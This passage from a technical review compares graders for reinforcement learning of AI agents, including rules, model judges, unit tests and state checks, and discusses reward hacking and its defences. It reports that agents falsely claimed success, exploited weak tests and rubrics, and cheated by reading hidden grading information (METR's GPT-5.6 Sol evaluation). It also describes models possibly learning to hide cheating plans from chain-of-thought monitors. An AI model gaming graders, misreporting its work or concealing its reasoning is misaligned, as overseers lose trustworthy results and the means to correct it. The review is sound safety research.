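| GPT-4o judge | 83.1 | 36.0 | 69.8% |

The rules are the better filter for demonstrations because the judge accepts more than three times as many failed attempts. For reinforcement learning, the comparison is less clear. If a quarter of attempts succeed, which is close to the average for these agents, the reward gap between successful and failed attempts is 0.52 for the rules and 0.71 for the judge. If errors are random, the judge would give a slightly stronger training signal, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

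But the errors are systematic. A student can learn to answer with only the park's name, which the rule accepts. Some of the judge's errors are more dangerous because they would reward false claims. In one attempt, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

The rules also distorted comparisons between agents. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which put the Qwen2.5-VL agent ahead. These agents and judges are old, and newer judges such as the Universal Verifier mark far fewer failed attempts as successes.

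Dong, Ma and colleagues sampled 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, July 2026). They concluded that 23 of these verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task correctly, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
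|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

WorkArena's programs check specific records in a business application, and the audit found no wrong verdicts there. WebArena often checks the text of an answer, but a correct answer can be written in many ways. Checking the end state doesn't always prevent errors, since OSWorld's programs inspect the state of a desktop computer and still missed eight valid solutions.

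One of the broken OSWorld tasks was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The AssistantBench tasks run on the live web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. In GRPO, an impossible task mostly wastes compute.

The 10.7% share of correct work among the recorded failures can be consistent with *AgentRewardBench*, where the rules rejected 44% of successes. If a quarter of attempts succeed and the rules reject 44% of those, about 13% of the recorded failures would actually be successes. The studies aren't independent, though, because 93 of the 150 attempts came from the *AgentRewardBench* collection. Dong and colleagues sampled no recorded successes, so their audit can't measure how often the same programs accept failures.

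### Tests that accept wrong work

For Arctic-SWE, a framework for training software agents by reinforcement learning, the data company Snowflake audited 21,099 repair tasks from three public data sets. Of these, 17,861 passed the standard validation, in which the tests fail on the original code and pass on the developers' repair. This validation doesn't check whether the tests would also pass on a wrong repair.

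Snowflake gave an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B each task, the developers' repair and the tests, and had it try to write a plausible but wrong repair that passed the tests. It succeeded on 5,351 of the validated tasks, or 30%. One task asked for a component called EnumMeta to be renamed EnumType. The tests only checked that something called EnumType could be imported, so a single line that made EnumType another name for EnumMeta passed all 20 tests without renaming anything.

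The 30% is the share of tasks for which an agent trying to find a wrong repair found one that passed. It isn't a false-positive rate, and a student might rarely write such a repair. However, the agent may have missed weaknesses in the remaining tasks.

To measure the effect on training, Snowflake had the same agent strengthen the tests for 4,889 tasks, then trained one student with the original tests and another with the stronger tests. The second student did better on new problems at every checkpoint, and after 200 training steps it had passed the best score the first student reached in 350. But by step 250 it appeared to solve only 29.0% of the training tasks on every attempt, compared with 40.9% for the first student. The tasks were identical, so much of the difference probably came from wrong repairs that the original tests accepted.

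Another experiment compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit with training on 7,500 that had passed only the standard validation. The students trained on the audited tasks scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher at all five checkpoints. This conflicts with the study in Gupta and Joshi's survey in which incomplete tests barely affected accuracy on new problems. The effect seems to depend on how easily the student can write a wrong answer that passes the tests.

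Better tests also didn't improve every result. With Snowflake's full training method, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 3,606 unaudited tasks and 65.0% after training on the 7,500 audited ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder repairs, it scored 38.3% both times.

### Tests and a judge on the same desktop tasks

Wei and colleagues also compared their programs directly with a model judge. People graded 120 attempts, and the programs and the judge graded the same attempts against the same checklists. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, while the judge matched it on 95.

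The difference was much smaller for single checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the program and 92.2% for the judge. But one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task, so small error rates per item add up when a task has around seven items.

The judge first read the agent's actions and reasoning to find the relevant steps, then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more. Important mistakes were often tiny on screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. The test program read the cell contents directly instead of relying on screenshots. In other applications, the evidence had scrolled out of the judge's view.

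The comparison favours tests in some ways. The benchmark includes only tasks that a program can fully check, and the judge had no access to the files or settings that the program read. The *CUA-Universe* judge, which had such evidence, agreed with people far more often, but on different tasks with different labels.

The program's lead over the judge also came mostly from debugging. Before the repairs, the program agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 tasks, 6 points more than the judge's 79.2%. The repairs raised its agreement to 94.1%. The repair process used a language model to flag suspicious verdicts, so this result supports using a judge to improve tests as well as using tests instead of a judge.

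### Students trained with each grader

Wang and colleagues tested which grader trains the better student, something that agreement with people doesn't show. They used Agent World Model, their collection of 1,000 generated applications such as online shops, booking systems and project planners. The agent calls tools to read and change each application's database instead of clicking on a screen.

They trained Qwen3 students with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each task, and report no imitation stage. Training used 3,315 tasks in 526 of the applications. For each size, they compared three graders:

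- **Judge only:** GPT-5 read the trajectory.
- **Code only:** A program compared the database before and after the attempt and checked the final answer.
- **Combined:** GPT-5 read both the trajectory and the program's report.

The table shows the student models' scores, in percent, on three benchmarks that were not part of training. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions. τ²-bench consists of customer service conversations, and the table gives the share of tasks solved in one try and in up to four tries. MCP-Universe uses real online services, such as maps and financial data.

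| Student and grader | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one try | τ²-bench, four tries | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| Combined | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8 billion, untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
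| Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| Combined | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14 billion, untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| Combined | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The combined grader produced the best score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied for the best in the other. Training with either grader alone sometimes lowered scores. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 36.69% of τ²-bench tasks in one try before training, 31.03% after training with the judge alone, and 29.50% after training with the code grader alone.

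The judge-only student scored higher than the code-only student in 8 of the 12 comparisons, including all three on MCP-Universe. Code had a clear advantage only for the 8-billion-parameter student, and not on every benchmark. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the judge alone was the weakest grader and that code alone improved on it. Some differences are also very small. The MCP-Universe scores imply a set of 179 tasks, so the difference between 6.15% and 6.70% is a single task.

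The combined grader's lead is more consistent, but it may not come entirely from the extra evidence. The combined grader gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0.1 for a partly completed one, while the code-only grader gave only 1 or 0. GRPO can magnify the 0.1. If one attempt in a group of 16 makes partial progress and the rest score 0, its advantage is +3.87, the same as a single full success would get. The comparison would have been fairer if the code-only grader had also given partial credit.

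GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the generated applications and found at least one bug in 74. These bugs make rigid test code less reliable than it would be on a well-tested clone, so the results may understate how well code alone can grade tasks.

The GPT-5 judge cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or roughly 0.2 cents per verdict. Judging the longest run, which had 96 steps, cost about $170. In *OpenWebRL*, a judge for web tasks cost more than a cent per verdict.

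Wang and colleagues also measured how consistent the combined grader was. Three models each judged the same 100 trajectories five times, deciding whether the agent had completed the task.

| Judge | Same verdict all five times | Agreement between pairs of runs | Kappa across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 95.5% | 0.891 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 91.8% | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 76.3% | 88.1% | 0.728 |

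These figures measure repeatability, not accuracy. GPT-5, which supplied the training rewards, wasn't among the judges in this test, and the study reports no comparison with human verdicts.

### A judge that reads a database difference

In the combined grader, the checking program queries copies of the database from before and after the attempt and lists what changed. The judge, rather than the program, then uses this list and a written description of what would count as success or failure to classify the attempt as completed, partly completed, an agent error or an environment error.

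For the hotel booking, the report might show that the original booking for 20–25 December is still active alongside a new one for 21–26 December. A judge that saw only the confirmation page would miss that the original booking is still active, and so would a program that checked only for the new dates.

Wang and colleagues give an example of each kind of error. In one task, a tool error led an agent to create a duplicate event, and the agent then added a session to the wrong one. Every later tool call succeeded, so the trajectory looked fine, but the database showed that the intended event hadn't changed. In another task, the agent had to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. A program that expected a change would have rejected the attempt, but the trajectory showed that the agent had met the request.

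Fara-1.5 and *Echoverse* also check database changes, but the *Echoverse* judge isn't given the trajectory. False claims in the trajectory therefore can't mislead it, but it also can't recognise cases like the routine. A judge given the trajectory can recognise those cases but can be misled, so the better choice depends partly on how reliable the application is.

### A check that can cancel the judge's score

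A program's check can override the model judge's grade when some mistakes are unacceptable however good the rest of the work is. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning What to Change* for a tutoring agent that writes lessons and maintains each student's files, learning record and reminders. They call the method State-Verified Reinforcement Learning.

In one task, a student asked for help with conditional probability. The agent wrote an accurate handout, but then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's record as if the student had done work. A judge that read only the handout would have approved. Before training, the Qwen3.8-27B agent passed the judge's content assessment in 169 of 180 trials (93.9%), but only 92 (51.1%) also passed the checks on the records and the order of the steps.

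A content judge that passes 93.9% of attempts provides little training signal. If every attempt had that chance of passing, all eight attempts in a GRPO group would pass about 60% of the time.

The reward for an attempt is:

reward = (1 − *C*) × (0.35 × *T* + 0.35 × *P* + 0.30 × *J*)

*C* is 1 if the agent made a critical violation, such as changing a protected file or recording progress the student hadn't made, and 0 otherwise. *T* is the share of required changes the agent made, and *P* is the share of rules it followed about the order of work. A program calculates all three from copies of the workspace saved around every tool call, so it also catches a forbidden change the agent later reversed. *J* is the judge's score for content quality, from 0 to 1. The judge must cite specific evidence for its scores, such as a saved file.

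An agent that does everything required but writes a mediocre handout (*J* = 0.5) earns 0.85. An agent that writes a perfect handout but makes a false entry in the learning record earns 0, and the pipeline saves money by not calling the judge.

Wang and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, without an imitation stage, and tested it on 60 new ones. The share of trials that passed both the content assessment and the checks, weighted by task type, rose from 51.47% to 80.74%. The agent failed to leave the workspace in the required state in 63 of 180 trials before training and in 1 after, while the pass rate for content stayed at 93.9%.

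The agent may have learned caution more than judgement. On explanation tasks, where it mostly had to leave the records alone, it went from 13 to 30 successes in 30 trials. On tasks that required reading a student's history and then making a justified update, it stayed at 12 out of 30. On simple profile updates and on scheduling, it fell from 6 out of 6 to 4 out of 6, though these samples are tiny. The study didn't train an agent without the gate or without the judge, so it doesn't show how much each part of the reward contributed.

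### A judge that has to supply a counterexample

A judge can also produce evidence that a program then checks. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Arbiter to find faults in solutions to programming contest problems. The model being trained here is the judge, not an agent that performs tasks.

Arbiter reads the problem and a proposed solution, and can write and run its own tests. If it rejects the solution, it must submit code that generates an input on which the solution should fail. A program then checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, runs the solution on it, and compares the output with that of a correct solution that Arbiter isn't given.

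At first, Deng and colleagues tried rewarding only correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training solutions were wrong, the judge could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one, and its accuracy on a separate set stayed between 56% and 58% while its training reward rose. They then divided the reward for a correct rejection into parts:

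| What the judge achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correctly rejects the solution | 0.05 |
| Submits code that runs | 0.05 |
| Generates an input that obeys the rules | 0.10 |
| The solution fails on that input | 0.75 |
| Names the correct type of failure | 0.05 |

The judge earns a reward of only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a solution without a working counterexample, and up to 1 for rejecting it with one. After reinforcement learning, the judge, trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found working counterexamples for 62.67% of wrong solutions, up from 40.61%. On a benchmark that also included correct solutions, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.41% to 87.41%.

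Acceptances can't be held to the same standard of evidence, because a failing input proves that a solution is wrong, but not finding one doesn't prove that it's right. A correct acceptance therefore earns the full reward of 1 without any proof. On the harder half of the benchmark, the published rates imply that one version of the judge accepted 46 of 420 wrong solutions and rejected 49 of 210 correct ones. An extra penalty for false acceptances reduced them to 31 but raised false rejections to 78. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final version.

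Arbiter chose between finished solutions and helped another model revise its work, but it was not used to reward an agent in training. When it picked from 64 solutions by a 30-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 66.2% for a random choice to 82.6%, close to the 86.3% of a perfect judge. A similar judge for hotel bookings might have to submit a database query showing that the old booking still exists, much as the Probe in *VeriCUA* returns screenshots to support its findings.

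### Choosing a grader

The costs and errors of these graders depend mostly on what evidence the developer can get, and how many correct outcomes a task allows.

| Grader | Evidence | Typical error | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | How the code behaves on chosen inputs | Accept a wrong repair that the author didn't anticipate | Very cheap to run, but strengthening them takes work | Software repair and programming |
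| End-state check | Databases, files and settings | Rejects a valid alternative or misses an unlisted side effect | Very cheap to run, but needs a controlled application and debugging | Cloned sites and desktop applications with a definite result |
| Judge of a recording | Screenshots, actions and sometimes the final answer | Accepts a failure that looks like a success | From about 0.2 cents to more than a cent per verdict in the training runs here, and more for elaborate judges | Live websites and open-ended requests |
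| Judge with a database difference | The trajectory and a list of changes | Believes a misleading trajectory or relies on an incomplete list | The cost of both the judge and the checking code | Cloned or generated applications that sometimes malfunction |
| State check that can cancel the judge's score | Saved work and every change to the records | Gives no credit when a rule is wrong, and may teach too much caution | Detailed rules for each task, but fewer calls to the judge | Work that needs good content and must not damage records |
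| Judge with a counterexample | The result of running the work on a chosen input | Accepts faulty work when it can't find a failure | Many tool calls, plus correct solutions for training | Programming, and perhaps other work where a program can prove a failure |

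## What happens when the student optimises against the grader

Any of these graders can pass an audit and then become less accurate during training without changing. Reinforcement learning makes accepted attempts more common, including those the grader accepted by mistake, so later attempts contain more of whatever it gets wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the student does the task no better. This can happen without any intent on the student's part, as long as the grader makes a mistake that the student can trigger repeatedly. Random grading noise does much less harm because the student can't reliably trigger it.

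The problem predates agent training. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study of language models trained against a learned scoring model. Past a certain point, more training lowered their scores from a more trusted "gold" model.

### A rare mistake over sixteen updates

Suppose the hotel judge that never notices a double booking catches every other kind of failure and accepts 70% of real successes. At first, 20 of every 100 attempts succeed, 2 are double bookings and 78 fail in other ways. The judge wrongly accepts 2 of the 80 failures, a false-positive rate of only 2.5%.

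As a simple model of training, suppose each update multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by 1 plus its average reward. The multiplier is 1.7 for real successes, 2 for double bookings and 1 for other failures. After one update, the three are in the ratio 34 to 4 to 78, or about 29%, 3% and 67% of attempts.

| Updates | Real successes | Double bookings | Other failures | Accepted by the judge | False-positive rate |
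|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 12% | 28% | 54% | 29% |
| 8 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 75% | 87% |
| 16 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 87% | 99.9% |

The developer sees the acceptance rate, which rises throughout. The real success rate peaks at 71% after seven updates and then falls.

Double bookings take over because the judge accepts all of them but only 70% of real successes. If it accepted every real success, both would grow at the same rate, and double bookings would level off at about 9% of attempts. False negatives can therefore make a systematic false positive more dangerous.

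In real training, a student finds some of the grader's mistakes more readily than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment where they planted known biases in a judge, so that they could see when hacking began. They compared how easily a student could discover and exploit each bias, and also tried using an agent to detect the start of hacking from the training logs.

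### Weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured the effect on written answers to medical and science questions, not on agent tasks. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, learned by GRPO. The judge, which marked each criterion in a rubric as met or not met, was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and counted a mark as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

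| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credits from even the judge with 83% agreement were wrong. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to small models.

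Part of the rise may be due to chance rather than to the student exploiting the grader. Judges are inconsistent, so some criteria change from "not met" to "met" by chance at every check. Once a student stops improving, these changes make up a larger share of the new credits. But chance doesn't explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off.

A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, showed the same divergence. The student trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The student trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last check. The strong judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as often, but the mix of error types was almost the same. Using a better judge may therefore make the same weaknesses harder to exploit without removing them.

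### A warning signal from the student

Running three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. The student first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. The program then calculates how probable the student finds each word fragment of those answers, with the rubric and without it:

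gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If a typical fragment has a probability of 40% with the rubric and 30% without it, the gap is about ln 0.30 − ln 0.40 = −0.29. A gap near zero means the student already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training, while the training reward kept rising until at or near the end. A developer could stop training when the gap stops closing.

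The signal is fairly coarse. Its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's peak, in runs that lasted at least 450 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting. Because the gap measures how far the student has learned the rubric, it can't reveal a requirement that the rubric leaves out.

### When the rubric leaves something out

With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred answers from the medical student model trained with the strong judge over the untrained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

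The panel also rated the answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The trained student gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content. It's easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that the student met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

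Using the strong judge instead of the weak one still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. But the strong judge couldn't penalise faults it wasn't instructed to look for. The Universal Verifier's separate search for side effects is meant to catch some of these faults.

The comparison relies on models for the verdicts on overall quality too, and people might weigh completeness against length differently.

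### Rising hits in PROBE

*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case with tool-using agents. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, was an auditor that played a customer and tried to expose rule-breaking by a flight-booking agent. The auditor earned a reward when the agent broke one of 20 rules. Programs checked 16 of the rules, and during training a language model judged the other four. One of those four required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking.

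Most of the judge's flags were wrong. It had seemed dependable because it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when Mishra and colleagues repeated the question. Two people then labelled 208 cases for them and disagreed on only one. Of the remaining 207, the judge flagged 159 as violations (77%) and the people flagged 42 (20%). Only 38 of the judge's 159 flags (24%) were right.

These counts give a false-positive rate of 73% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so the reward gap was only about 0.17. The two annotators helped write the paper, which is a weakness, but their near-perfect agreement suggests that the cases weren't especially ambiguous.

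Mishra and colleagues compared three training methods:

- **GRPO:** The judge's hits on the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 across checkpoints. A program that looked for real unconfirmed changes confirmed none of them.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** This method trains the model to prefer the best of four attempts to the worst, ignoring the size of the difference. The judge's hits showed no such rise.
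- **GFlowNet:** This method trains the model to produce attempts in proportion to their reward. Mishra and colleagues report no trend for it.

We can't yet conclude that DPO is safe, because it still learns from whichever attempt scores highest, so a false hit can determine which attempt it reinforces. Mishra and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs, so the difference between the methods could be partly due to chance.

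The damage to the final result was small. When programs rescored all 20 rules, the number of broken rules exposed by the best auditors fell from 12 to 11, and no method changed rank. The judge had scored only four of the rules. The reward gave half credit for the second hit on a rule in a conversation and none for later hits. In the original scoring, the GRPO auditor recorded 40% more hits than the DPO auditor but exposed the same number of rules.

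### Tests under the same pressure

Models can also game graders that are programs, even when the tests are complete. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids.

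METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

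The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, and METR considers none of the three robust. Discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having detected the cheating, because undetected cheating would count as success.

This was an evaluation, so it doesn't show which rewards, if any, taught the model to cheat. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect the rate. But a training program that relied on the same tests would have rewarded every extra success in the last row. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

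### Defences during training

Regular human audits work best if people check the attempts that the judge accepted. At the start of the hotel example, double bookings make up 2% of all attempts but 12.5% of the accepted ones. A random sample of 30 from all attempts would miss them 55% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for a sample of 30 accepted attempts. After eight updates, about a third of the accepted attempts would be double bookings.

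A human audit assumes that people can recognise a double booking, which may require access to the hotel's database. It also has to happen while there is time to act on the results. Mishra and colleagues needed only about 200 labels to expose their judge's flaws, but they had already trained with it. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) described manual monitoring as the only general remedy for reward hacking so far, and said it was unlikely to scale as agents' work became more complex. Checking only a sample reduces the labour, but a small sample can miss a rare exploit.

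A held-out grader can run more often. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge, which supplies the reward, and a stronger model from a different family both grade the student every 20 steps on tasks unlike those in training. A widening gap between their scores and a rising share of criteria that only the training judge counts as met are both warnings of hacking. The developer also tracks the ordinary training reward, because a defence could reduce hacking just by slowing learning.

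The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues is the best evidence here for using a held-out judge, because the panel's scores levelled off while the weak judge's reward kept rising. But a held-out judge can share mistakes with the training judge, and if both use the same rubric, both will miss whatever it omits. Occasional comparisons without the rubric would help. The held-out grades also have to stay out of the reward, or the student will learn to optimise against them too.

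Retraining the judge on the student's latest attempts addresses the cause more directly. The developer collects fresh attempts, obtains correct labels for them, trains the judge on the labelled attempts and resumes training the student. The labels must come from people, a program or a better-informed judge, because a judge that learns from its own verdicts will keep its mistakes. Each round of retraining covers only the exploits found so far. There is less evidence for this defence than for held-out graders. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, suggest updating rubrics during training as a next step but didn't test it.

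Two other methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* repairs defects before reinforcement learning starts. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the student never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the student to specialise in one faulty criterion, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

To protect the grader, the tests, reference answers and scoring program should be kept outside the sandbox, where the student can't read or alter them. This would have addressed some of the cheating METR saw, in which GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the grading that the task was meant to hide. A model judge is harder to isolate than a program that reads a database, because it has to read at least some of what the student produces.

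OpenAI published recommendations for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these recommendations include having agents and people check training tasks, penalising attempts to hack the environment, and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. OpenAI also suggests having models from current training runs attack the sandbox to find its weak points.

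In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that frontier models should train without live internet access, and that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Under the first recommendation, a web agent would have to practise on cloned sites. The recommendations come from one company and don't show how much each measure reduces reward hacking.

### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

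OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see the student's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. If a grader penalises a student for writing that it plans to cheat, the student may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. The developer would then lose one of the clearest signs of reward hacking.

A grader that can't read the student's reasoning has less evidence. Suppose a student guesses which room is cheapest and happens to be right. The screenshots and the booking look fine, but the reasoning might reveal the guess. In another attempt, the reasoning might show that the student took "pay at the property" to mean free cancellation. Without the reasoning, the grader is more likely to reward both attempts.

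The loss is probably small for outcome scores, since the database shows whether the booking is correct, and larger for process scores. It also affects the judge's efficiency. In the *OpenComputer* comparison, for example, the judge used both the agent's reasoning and its actions to find the relevant steps.

A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, as long as its findings don't feed into the reward. But if developers repeatedly change the training until the alerts stop, they may create some of the same pressure indirectly.

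Hiding the reasoning from the grader only prevents the grader from rewarding it for looking honest. Training still affects the reasoning, because under GRPO a successful cheat reinforces the reasoning that came before it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models did not seem to make their behaviour meaningfully harder to predict from their reasoning. That finding may not hold for longer training or newer models.

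Developers have also broken the rule by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had exposed the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, to graders during training. It found no clear decline in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis.

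A similar error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the error also affected two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer therefore needs to check what the grader actually receives, not just what it was designed to receive.

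METR considers OpenAI's restraint in this area a good sign, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open and easy to detect. It would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't usually get before release.
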